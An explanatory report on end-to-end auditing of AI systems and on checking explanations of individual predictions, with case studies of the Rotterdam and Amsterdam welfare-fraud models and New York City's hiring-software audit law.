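# Auditing AI systems from end to end and explaining their individual predictions

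## What an AI audit is and what an explanation of one prediction is

An AI audit examines an AI system against stated criteria, such as a law, a technical standard or the developer's own published principles. An end-to-end audit covers the system's model, purpose, data, testing and users, and its effects on other people. An explanation of one prediction, also called a local explanation, is an account of why a system gave a particular output for a particular person or question. Regulators, companies and researchers apply both to systems that screen job applicants, score borrowers, flag benefit claims for investigation and answer questions in ordinary language. An explanation is itself a claim about the system, so auditors need to be able to check it.

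### The model and the system around it

Here, a model is a set of rules that a computer has worked out from past examples. Suppose a bank uses one to decide on loans. The model takes in features, which are input variables such as income or the number of missed payments, and returns a score, such as a 31 percent chance that the applicant will default. To turn scores into decisions, the bank chooses a threshold, perhaps 25 percent, and refuses everyone who scores above it. Besides the model, the system includes this threshold, the database that supplies the payment records, the screen on which a loan officer reads the score, and any power the officer has to overrule it.

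An accurate model can therefore be part of a system that treats people badly. The payment records may belong to someone else with the same name, or the officer may never overrule anything, and testing the model would reveal neither fault. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) illustrates the danger with an example from aviation. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after an update to the control software went into service without adequate review and without training that would have let pilots counter its errors. Aerospace auditors have to use system-level tests to look for system-level faults. AI auditors mostly do not. The paper cites a count in which more than 57 percent of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3 percent targeted the full system. In late 2024, Davis and colleagues searched 4,259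 documents and found 58 that treated the connections between components as a central concern. Nearly two-thirds of the 58 proposed a method instead of applying an existing one.

The distinction between a model and a system also matters legally. Under a recital of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, a model becomes an AI system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, drew a similar distinction when regulators accused it of violating privacy with a system trained on up to three billion images. It said its recognition algorithm was a neutral component, separate from the database. The company kept operating in most of the United States but not in the EU, Canada or Australia. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) uses the case to illustrate how unclear the boundary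 is, but attributes the outcomes mainly to differences in privacy law.

### Audits, evaluations, red teams and certificates

Definitions of an audit differ. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) starts from a software engineering standard that defines an audit as an independent evaluation of whether products and processes conform to regulations, standards, plans and procedures. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology. It calls the combined examination of technology and process "assurance", partly because "audit" suggests punishment after something has gone wrong.

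*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between evaluation, verification and auditing. An evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises a model, a system or the organisation behind it. Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true. An audit may draw on both, but it has to end in an assurance that the company's information is accurate or that the company meets a standard. For example, a score of 90 percent on a benchmark is the result of an evaluation. It becomes audit evidence when the auditor knows what score the standard requires and has checked that the company ran the test as it reported.

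In a red-team test, people use methods from computer security to try to make a system fail. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the usual aim as covering the whole range of harms a system could cause, and adds that the practice lacks a coherent theory. A red team can prove that a system has a failure but not that it has none, since nobody can try every input. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) therefore places the method inside a wider programme of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

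An examination can lead to a certificate, a mark showing buyers that a product meets a standard. Brundage and colleagues cite the UL safety mark, which appears on 22 billion products a year, and the EU's notified bodies, accredited outside firms that review and test high-risk products. Certification suits AI systems poorly because developers keep changing them after release. Brundage and colleagues propose that a certificate lapse once the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

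Who conducts an audit matters as much as what they examine. Internal auditors work for the developer, so they can see training data and unfinished versions of the model and can intervene before launch. But they share the company's interests, and Raji and colleagues concede that their work can become reputation management. External auditors are more independent but usually have less access. They can still learn a good deal from outputs alone. One outside audit of face-analysis software found large gaps in error rates between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. The distinction between internal and external auditors is less clear when the developer pays outside evaluators. *FLARE-AI* (2026) counts evaluators under contract to the developer as second parties and reserves "third party" for independent ones. Brundage and colleagues do allow developers to engage third-party auditors, but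 want other ways of paying them explored urgently. Their assurance levels grade, among other things, how much an audit's conclusion depends on trusting the company's own claims.

### An internal audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, designed their framework for a company's own auditors to examine a product before its release. Each stage produces documents so that someone can later reconstruct who decided what.

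| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Clarify the purpose of the product and the principles it must meet | Ethical review of the use case; social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who builds the product and how its parts connect; begin listing possible failures | Stakeholder map; system map; report on interviews with staff |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and look for gaps | Audit checklist; model cards and datasheets, which describe the models and the datasets |
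| Testing | Try to provoke the failures on the list | Test results; chart ranking risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and decide what to change | Mitigation plan; design history file; summary report |

The list of failures comes from failure modes and effects analysis, a safety engineering method in which a team asks how each part of a design could fail and what would happen if it did. Raji and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the method for ethical risks in AI products at this scale.

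Their worked example is an invented consultancy, Company X, whose invented client runs photo booths and wants a smile detector to trigger the camera. At the scoping stage, the main risk seems to be annoyed customers. Mapping then shows that failures are likely to affect people with autism and people from cultures with other conventions about smiling in photographs. During artifact collection, the auditors learn from the datasheet for the training images that about 78 percent of the faces belong to people aged 45 or under. The model card includes a warning against taking a smile as proof of happiness. Tests show that the detector works worse for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with the company's principle of non-discrimination. The use of face images also raises a privacy problem. At the reflection stage, the company might retrain the model on more varied faces, leave the automatic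 trigger off until a customer chooses it, and add a notice about how it stores face data. It could approve the product once those conditions were met.

Company X's second client, also hypothetical, wants a tool to screen reports of child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family that might have recovered, and a miss could leave a child injured or dead. The same five stages may lead the consultancy to stall or cancel the project. The two invented cases show how the stages fit together, but they aren't evidence that the stages catch faults in real products. The framework also doesn't specify how close to equal the detector's performance across groups must be for the auditors to accept it.

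### Before, during and after the model runs

An outside inspector needs a procedure that works on a system already in use. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, commissioned one on the initiative of the Spanish authority. The resulting *Checklist for AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell, 2023) ties most of its questions to articles of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. According to the EDPB's *AI Auditing*, the checklist is an outside expert's work and not the Board's official position.

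Galdon Clavell divides the life of a system into three periods and names the kinds of bias that enter in each. Before the model runs, the inspector checks where the training data came from, whether the sample resembles the people the system will be used on, and whether a seemingly neutral variable stands in for a protected trait such as ethnicity. While the model runs, the inspector checks its rates of false positives and false negatives, and whether it treats people differently depending on a sensitive characteristic. Afterwards, the inspector checks whether staff can intervene in the decision, whether affected people can contest the result, and whether anyone monitors for errors. Most of the work falls before and after the model runs, because a model can perform very well on its own measures and still do harm in use.

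In the bias test, the inspector compares the share of one group that receives an outcome, p1, with the share of another, p2, by computing the risk difference, p1 − p2, and the risk ratio, p1/p2. If a system flags 30 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 1.5. The inspector can't tell from either figure whether the gap is unlawful or what caused it. For high-risk systems, Galdon Clavell recommends an additional adversarial audit after launch, in which auditors gather evidence from outside, such as by interviewing users or creating fake profiles. Such an audit also tests whether the developer told the truth during the main audit.

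The auditors write an internal report, a public one and periodic follow-ups. Unlike financial auditors, they also propose repairs and report on whether the repairs worked, so they partly judge their own advice. Galdon Clavell acknowledges that the procedure is limited because it starts from an existing system and so does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist, although the inspector does check whether the developer compared it with less intrusive options. An audit before launch, like the one at Company X, can still end with no system being launched.

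In *Why we need to audit algorithms and AI from end to end*, Oliver Marsh, head of technology research at the campaigning organisation AlgorithmWatch, argues that an audit should cover the whole chain from the choice of a purpose through data, training and interfaces to the business model. His main example is the labelling of harmful text and images so that a model can learn to avoid producing them. OpenAI and Meta outsourced this work to Sama, a company that paid people in Kenya between 1.30 and 2 US dollars an hour to look at material that included extreme and sometimes sexual violence. Some had answered advertisements for call centre jobs. At the other end of the chain, people use image generators to make degrading sexual pictures of real women, a harm that good labelling helps to reduce. An auditor who looked only at outputs would record the labelling as a safety measure and miss the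 harm to the workers who did it.

An audit needs criteria, but no single standard covers both wages in Nairobi and fake images in Berlin. Marsh distrusts standardised frameworks and does not propose such a standard. He would have groups with different expertise each audit a part of the chain, using whichever law fits it. For the labellers, EU rules on corporate supply chains may be more useful than the AI Act. This approach would take many investigations, and someone would still have to combine their findings.

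### What an explanation claims

A global explanation describes what a model relies on across all its outputs, and it can differ from the explanation of any one output. For example, missed payments may have the strongest influence on a bank's scores overall, but a low income may be why the bank refuses an applicant who never missed a payment.

Some models are simple enough that a person can follow how they reach a prediction. A table that assigns points for five facts about an applicant is an interpretable model, since anyone can add up the points. Nobody can read a large neural network this way, so analysts use a separate method after training to produce a post hoc explanation. This explanation may assign each feature a share of the prediction, as Shapley values do, or give a counterfactual, which is a change in the inputs that would have produced a different output.

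*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation in a form that an auditor can test. For a model f and a person x, the explanation consists of a region R containing x and a simple rule g that should match f inside R. The region might be "applicants with an income under 30,000 and more than two missed payments", and the rule "refuse". The local loss is the share of cases in R on which g and f disagree. If the model approves 15 percent of these applicants, the loss is 0.15. Several popular methods fit this definition, but Shapley values do not, because they have no clear region.

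A low loss is one sign of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these highlights because they could tell which answers were likely to be correct, but the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers. Human approval therefore cannot establish faithfulness. One alternative is to delete the words an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes, although this assumes each word contributes independently of the others.

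Jacovi and Goldberg are equally suspicious of interpretable models, and regard their interpretability as a claim until someone has tested it. They also don't expect any explanation of a complex model to be perfectly faithful, since any simplification loses information. They therefore ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is, to judge whether it is faithful enough for a particular task and kind of input.

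### What the auditor can see

How thoroughly anyone can test such claims depends on their access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can submit inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind each output. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and its activations (the values it computes while handling an input), and can train it further. Outside-the-box access covers information about the system's development, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests.

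Papers differ on whether white-box access includes training data. Brundage and colleagues include it, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that auditors with white-box access typically do not get it. An auditor who reports "white-box access" should therefore say whether it included the data. The 2024 paper also treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit because it yields concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Black-box access may not be enough to explain individual predictions. Casper and colleagues find that methods limited to inputs and outputs often fail to identify which features caused a decision, and that a company can manipulate these methods to hide a harmful feature.

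### How audits and explanations depend on each other

Audits use single cases as evidence. In guidance for the EU's own institutions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), treats interpretability and explainability as necessary for complying with everything else it covers. *XAudit* (2022) analyzes mathematically how much explanations can add to what an auditor learns from predictions. In its setup, an auditor sends cases to a company's data scientist, receives a prediction and an explanation for each, and tries to learn whether the model is sensitive to a given feature. Counterfactuals help greatly, but anchors, which specify a region where the prediction stays the same, may in the worst case give the auditor no more information than the predictions alone.

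A model's stated reasons help an auditor only if they are true. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring software built on language models, starts from the principle that "a decision is only as auditable as its stated basis". The auditors checked whether the software's stated reasons agreed with the applicant's résumé. This can expose an invented qualification, but it does not establish that the model based its decision on the stated reason, even if that reason is correct.

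Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show how hard the stronger check is for outsiders. They imagine applicants who distrust a company and pool the decisions and explanations they have received. To test one explanation, the group needs other people who fall inside its region. Suppose the region spans half the range of each of 20 features, and people are spread evenly and independently across all of them. The region then contains about one person in a million, so a pool of 10,000 applicants would almost never include a second. They prove more generally that an auditor needs more cases as the regions get smaller, and with many features the regions are often so small that the check is impossible in practice. They conclude that groups of users cannot verify explanations of this kind, even when a campaigning organisation coordinates them, and that the task needs an outside auditor with access to the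 model or even to its training data. Such an auditor could measure the loss directly, but a low loss would be only a minimum requirement, because an explanation can match the model throughout its region and still mislead in some other way.

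## Welfare fraud scores in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

Outside auditors rarely get to examine a government's model directly. Rotterdam and Amsterdam allowed it after reporters at Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the code, data and documents behind the cities' systems for checking welfare claims. Rotterdam ranked people who already received welfare, using a model too complicated for anyone to read. Amsterdam screened new applications with Smart Check, whose designers chose a readable model and tested it for bias before using it on anyone. They had reason to be careful. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child care benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, and resigned over it in 2021.

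### Rotterdam's 500 decision trees

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare, too many for the city to interview regularly. From 2017 to 2021 the city used a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank them by risk of fraud, and each year it called in roughly the top 1,000. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood and command of Dutch. Some inputs were caseworkers' opinions of the person, including comments on physical appearance.

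The model was a gradient boosting machine, which consists of many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person is a woman, and assigns the same number to everyone who reaches the same end point. Each of Rotterdam's trees had up to nine questions. The training program built 500 trees in sequence, each to reduce the errors left by the trees before it. To score a person, the model added up the 500 numbers and rescaled the total to between 0 and 1. A single tree can combine several facts about a person, so no input has a fixed effect. In one test, being a woman raised the average score by 0.022 for people without children and by 0.018 for people with them.

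The city trained the model on people it had already investigated, who were not representative of people on welfare. It had chosen some at random, others after anonymous tips, and others in campaigns aimed at one group, such as young men in a particular neighbourhood. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with about 21 percent in a random sample. Lighthouse Reports found only 52 people under 27 in the data, whereas a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and younger people got higher scores.

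The city and the reporters describe the consequences of a high score differently. In Gemeente Rotterdam's *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to the city council, the city's executive insisted that re-examinations were periodic conversations, not fraud investigations, and mostly turned up mistakes that staff could correct. Lighthouse Reports describes home visits in which investigators reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes, and small errors that cost people some or all of their benefits. In Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023), a committee convened by this Dutch NGO accepted risk scoring only under strict conditions, but would allow more inputs if the city used re-examinations to offer help instead of acting on suspicion.

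### How the reporters obtained the model

The reporters sent more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Of the dozens of cities they contacted, only Rotterdam would share its code. It also sent the list of inputs, its evaluations of the model and its data scientists' handbook. It released the trained model file later, when it faced possible court action. With that file, the reporters could score any person, real or invented.

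Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent charts of how each input was distributed. When the reporters opened the source code of the file containing the charts, they found the real records, without names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed them by accident and asked the reporters to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters kept the records for the analysis and decided to delete them after publication.

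The records didn't include the labels, which gave the result of each past investigation as "fraud" or "no fraud". The "fraud" label also covered unintentional breaches. Without the labels, the reporters could determine whom the model flagged but not whom it flagged wrongly.

### Scoring the same person twice

The simplest test they could run was statistical parity, which requires the model to flag the same share of each group:

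P(flagged | woman) = P(flagged | man)

The reporters counted the highest-scoring 10 percent as flagged, as the city's own code did. The ratio of the two shares is the risk ratio from Galdon Clavell's checklist, which resembles the impact ratio in New York City's audits of hiring software. The ratio does not show what causes a gap. Women might get higher scores because of their gender or because, for example, the women in the data were younger.

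To separate these causes, the reporters tested controlled statistical parity, which makes the same comparison while holding a person's other characteristics, C, fixed:

P(flagged | woman, C = c) = P(flagged | man, C = c)

The reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to "man" and everyone in the other to "woman", and compared each person's two scores. Some inputs had to change together. For example, a person recorded as a parent must have at least one child. The reporters found more than 130 such rules in the code and data.

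In this controlled test, the model was 1.25 times as likely to flag people when their gender was set to female as when it was set to male. The gap in average scores was about 0.01 in the original data and nearly 0.02 in the controlled test, so other differences between the men and women had partly offset the effect of gender. By contrast, parents appeared in the flagged group at almost 1.7 times the expected rate, but setting everyone to have one child made them only 1.09 times as likely to be flagged. Most of the gap for parents therefore came from characteristics that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship.

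Language mattered more than gender. About 20 inputs concerned language. When the reporters set all the inputs on command of Dutch to "poor", the model flagged nearly 2.22 times as many people as when they set them to "good". The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers it indirect discrimination by origin to select people as high-risk because of their language.

The reporters also built profiles, based partly on interviews with more than a dozen people who had been investigated. They changed every record in the data to fit the profile of a migrant mother, then that of a single Dutch man. The model was more than five times as likely to flag the migrant mother. Some of the resulting records were implausible, such as someone over 60 with a young child, so the size of that ratio is uncertain. The reporters repeated their tests on artificial data that resembled the original and mostly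 got similar results.

These tests are good evidence that gender and language raised scores by themselves, but they can't show that the model made more mistakes about women or migrants. If one group breaks the rules more often, an accurate model should flag more of its members, although the recorded rate may also depend on whom investigators checked in the past. The model wasn't very good at finding rule-breakers. According to the city's evaluation, it was 50 percent better than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing", which seems harsher than the city's figure warrants.

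### What the official auditors had said

The city's internal audit department and the national government both examined the system in 2021. The audit department reported in February, at the request of the official responsible for carrying out welfare policy. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021), which contains the government's answers to members of parliament, said that the developers had thought carefully about how to prevent bias and that the inputs included no protected characteristics "such as nationality". But the inputs that Lighthouse Reports later examined included gender and marital status, both of which Dutch equal treatment law protects. Whoever gave parliament that assurance could have checked it against the list of inputs without running the model.

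The city's independent Court of Audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, was more critical in April. Its report *gekleurde technologie* ("coloured technology") warned that low literacy could act as a proxy for a protected trait and that the city had done too little about it. The Court couldn't trace how the city had made its ethical choices. It also found that people called in for re-examination couldn't see what part the algorithm had played. The city accepted all six recommendations. Two years later, the reporters' experiment measured the language effect that the Court had warned about.

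Rotterdam's code contained a script to check whether the model flagged too many people of a given gender, age, district or relationship status. The city confirmed that it hadn't used the script, but said other internal tests had found bias that it couldn't remove. It changed the selection of inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. The city told Lighthouse Reports that its own tests had led to similar conclusions.

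The city then went back to choosing people at random. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023) describes plans for a replacement model that would be trained only on people the city had picked at random and built with "glass box" techniques, so that staff could better explain individual scores. By September 2023 the city had paused this work as well, so it never found out whether a readable model would have done better. By then, Amsterdam had tried a readable model on real applicants.

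### How Amsterdam's model produces reasons

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. A caseworker already reviewed every welfare application and could pass suspicious ones to investigators, who found nothing wrong in more than half of their cases. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find more errors among those it did investigate, and it hoped to save 2.4 million euros a year. Smart Check would take over the first screening, but its flag would not determine anyone's benefit. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's official public entry in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application merited investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would make the decision.

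The model used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age. The city dropped age after objections from its Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates. The council still called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running every applicant's data through an algorithm was disproportionate.

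Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Like Rotterdam's model, this kind of model consists of many small decision trees, but at first each tree may ask about only one feature. The training program goes through the features in turn, many times over, adding a small correction for each. It then adds together all the trees for a feature, which gives a single curve that anyone can draw on a chart. Finally, it can look for pairs of features that have a joint effect the separate curves miss, and add a term for each selected pair. For 15 features the formula is:

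log(p / (1 − p)) = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f15(x15) + the sum of fjk(xj, xk) over the selected pairs

Here p is the risk score and b is a starting value that is the same for everyone. The curve f1 gives the contribution of the first feature, x1, and so on for the other features. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, a scale on which contributions can be added.

The reasons for one score are the terms of this sum. The table shows them for an invented applicant, with invented numbers.

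| Term | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.05 |
| Earlier benefits | +0.30 |
| Assets | −0.15 |
| Number of addresses | +0.35 |
| Income | +0.10 |
| The other 11 features together | −0.20 |
| Pair: number of addresses and housing situation | +0.05 |
| Total | +0.50 |

A total of 0.50 corresponds to a risk score of 0.62. Amsterdam flagged applications that scored above 0.56, so the model would flag this one. The biggest reason is the number of addresses. If that feature and its pair had contributed nothing, the total would have been 0.10 and the score 0.52, and the application would not have been flagged.

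The contributions listed for an Amsterdam score are the numbers the model adds up to produce it, so an auditor with the model file can confirm them by addition. A post hoc explanation of Rotterdam's trees would have been an estimate that someone needed to check for faithfulness to the model. Amsterdam's contributions don't explain why more addresses should raise the score. The model learned that relationship from 3,400 past investigations, and the city admitted that deciding which of those cases had been "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective.

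### Tests that the city ran for the reporters

Amsterdam gave Lighthouse Reports its code and documentation almost as soon as the reporters asked, in early 2023, and shared several versions of the model. European data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records. The city and the reporters agreed that the reporters would write tests, city officials would run them on the real records, and the city would return only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement its reporters knew of.

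The totals for each group were the numbers of people the model rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed and wrongly passed. Officials produced them for eight ways of dividing applicants, by gender, three age limits, Dutch citizenship, Western citizenship and full-time or part-time parenthood. The totals covered three sets of data, from training to the live pilot, and the model before and after the city tried to correct its bias.

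The reporters had to trust these totals, since the city could have altered or invented them. They saw no sign that it had, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports. They were more concerned that the city couldn't fully reproduce its own work. Officials couldn't recreate the original split between training and test data, and the corrected model's figures differed from those in the city's bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions were much the same. Totals for one characteristic at a time also can't show what happened to people with a combination of them, such as migrant women.

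### The first bias test

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to find out which flags were right. There are four ways to compare the totals for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under this first model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the whole group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
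| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group (false positive share) | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who did not merit investigation (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Amsterdam chose the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. On that measure, the model was about 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. The gap was 70 percent when measured by the false positive rate. The false discovery rate was higher for Dutch applicants, meaning that a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

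The measures disagree because the groups differ in how many people merited investigation, at least in the investigators' judgement. The percentages in the table imply a share of about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch ones. Call this share r, the false discovery rate d, and the proportion of deserving cases that the model catches t. Then:

false positive rate = r/(1 − r) × d/(1 − d) × t

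If r differs between two groups, an imperfect model cannot give both groups the same d, the same t and the same false positive rate. A city therefore has to choose which inequality it will accept. The formula doesn't imply Lighthouse Reports' stronger claim that reducing one kind of bias always increases another.

The gap was wider between Western and non-Western nationalities, with the model almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western ones. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city made the same comparison for its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly investigate women and Dutch nationals.

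### Reweighting the training data

The city tried to correct the nationality bias by changing how much each past case counted in training. The standard formula for such weights, for a group g and a label y, is:

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

Reweighting gives each case a weight, calculated by dividing the share of cases one would expect to have its combination of group and label if the two were unrelated by the actual share in the data. In an invented example, 500 of 1,000 past cases are labelled investigation-worthy, including 240 of the 400 people with a non-Western nationality and 260 of the 600 with a Western one. If nationality and label were unrelated, one would expect 200 and 300. Each non-Western case with the label therefore gets a weight of 200/240, or 0.83, and each Western one gets 300/260, or 1.15. Among the cases without the label, the non-Western ones get 1.25 and the Western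 ones 0.88. After weighting, half of each group has the label. Amsterdam's actual weights moved in the same directions.

The model still does not use nationality as an input. Retraining changes the curves for features that are more common in one group, because those features now predict the label less strongly.

When the city tested the retrained model on the same applications, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The gap between men and women, which the city had not tried to correct, remained. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew substantially, but the city missed this because its bias analysis didn't cover parenthood.

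Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that equal results for migrants overall could hide unequal results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. The city was satisfied with its tests, which also showed that Smart Check was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. In its public Algorithm Register entry, the city said that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

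### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation. The table compares the share of each group that each method wrongly flagged.

| Method | By nationality | By gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More often Dutch | More often women |
| First model, on past applications | Non-Dutch 30% more likely; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Men 14% more likely |
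| Reweighted model, on past applications | Almost equal | More often men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | More often Dutch | Women 22% more likely |

The biases had largely reversed. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than caseworkers' flags.

The model probably flagged too many people because its threshold of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases were investigation-worthy, while caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of people. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those of two years earlier, or staff may have judged their cases differently. Part of the reversal may also be chance. If the model had screened 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 15 percent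 of them, a 22 percent gap would mean that it wrongly flagged 132 women and 108 men. A gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven, even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men.

### What the curves could and could not reveal

A readable model did have advantages. In Rotterdam, the reporters had to run an experiment to find out how much gender and language changed the scores. If Smart Check had used either one, a chart would have shown its effect. A committee of welfare recipients can also debate 15 features much more easily than 315 inputs spread over 500 trees, and Amsterdam did remove inputs after the Participation Council objected.

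The first model had no curve for nationality, but it still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often. To discover this, the city needed applicants' nationalities and the results of a second investigation, neither of which is part of the model. A wrongly flagged applicant could have received a complete and accurate list of reasons without learning about this disparity. Nobody could have seen from the curves that the threshold was too low for new applicants or that the bias would reverse, either.

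Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in a separate study of a black-box fraud model in a major Dutch city, *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. They used methods from system safety engineering to identify five types of hazard that the model could have introduced, and asked which of them explanations would reduce. Several major ones would have remained even with an interpretable model, because they arose in the institution's work before or after the model produced its score.

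### The decision to stop

The city's account of the pilot is more favourable than the reporters'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The platform gives no figures for these findings. Lighthouse Reports' conclusions are easier to check because it published the totals behind them, although those totals also came from the city. Neither side could compare the model directly with caseworkers during the pilot, because the model had replaced their screening. "Inconclusive" seems a fair description of the bias results from a single pilot of this size, but the city had promised more than that.

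Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating. He wanted perhaps 12 more months to test and refine it. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023, and the council endorsed the decision the following April. The project had cost an estimated 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

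Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that returning to the caseworkers also meant choosing a biased process. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

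## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has examined them for bias within the past year. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on July 5, 2023. In Rotterdam and Amsterdam, by contrast, outsiders could test only what the city chose to release. New York's required audit consists mainly of one calculation, repeated for different groups of applicants. It is much narrower than an audit that follows a system from its purpose to its effects.

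### Which tools and employers the law covers

The law applies to "automated employment decision tools". As Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* explains, these use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The law doesn't cover spreadsheets, junk mail filters, or software that helps set pay or choose whom to dismiss. The job must be based at a New York City office at least part of the time, or be a remote job attached to one. Employment agencies in the city also have to comply. Littler, an employment law firm, points out that employers don't need an audit to search a résumé database for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

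The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially assist or replace" narrowly in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023). A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the software's score the same weight as a recruiter's rating therefore needs no audit. When a similar definition was still a draft, Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* warned that most applicants scored by an algorithm might fall outside it. Employers also decide for themselves how much weight they give the score, and applicants have no way to check.

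### What the auditor does and what the employer discloses

The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or vendor or have a financial interest in either. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A vendor can still pay an outside firm for the audit. Such a firm is independent under the law, but a second party as *FLARE-AI* defines the term.

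The rules specify what the auditor must calculate but little else. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* uses the law as its case study and finds that the auditor has to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. While the city was drafting the rules, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, raised this problem and asked DCWP to say what makes an audit adequate (letter in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools*). An auditor can now meet the requirements with a table of past applicants that the employer supplies, without running the software.

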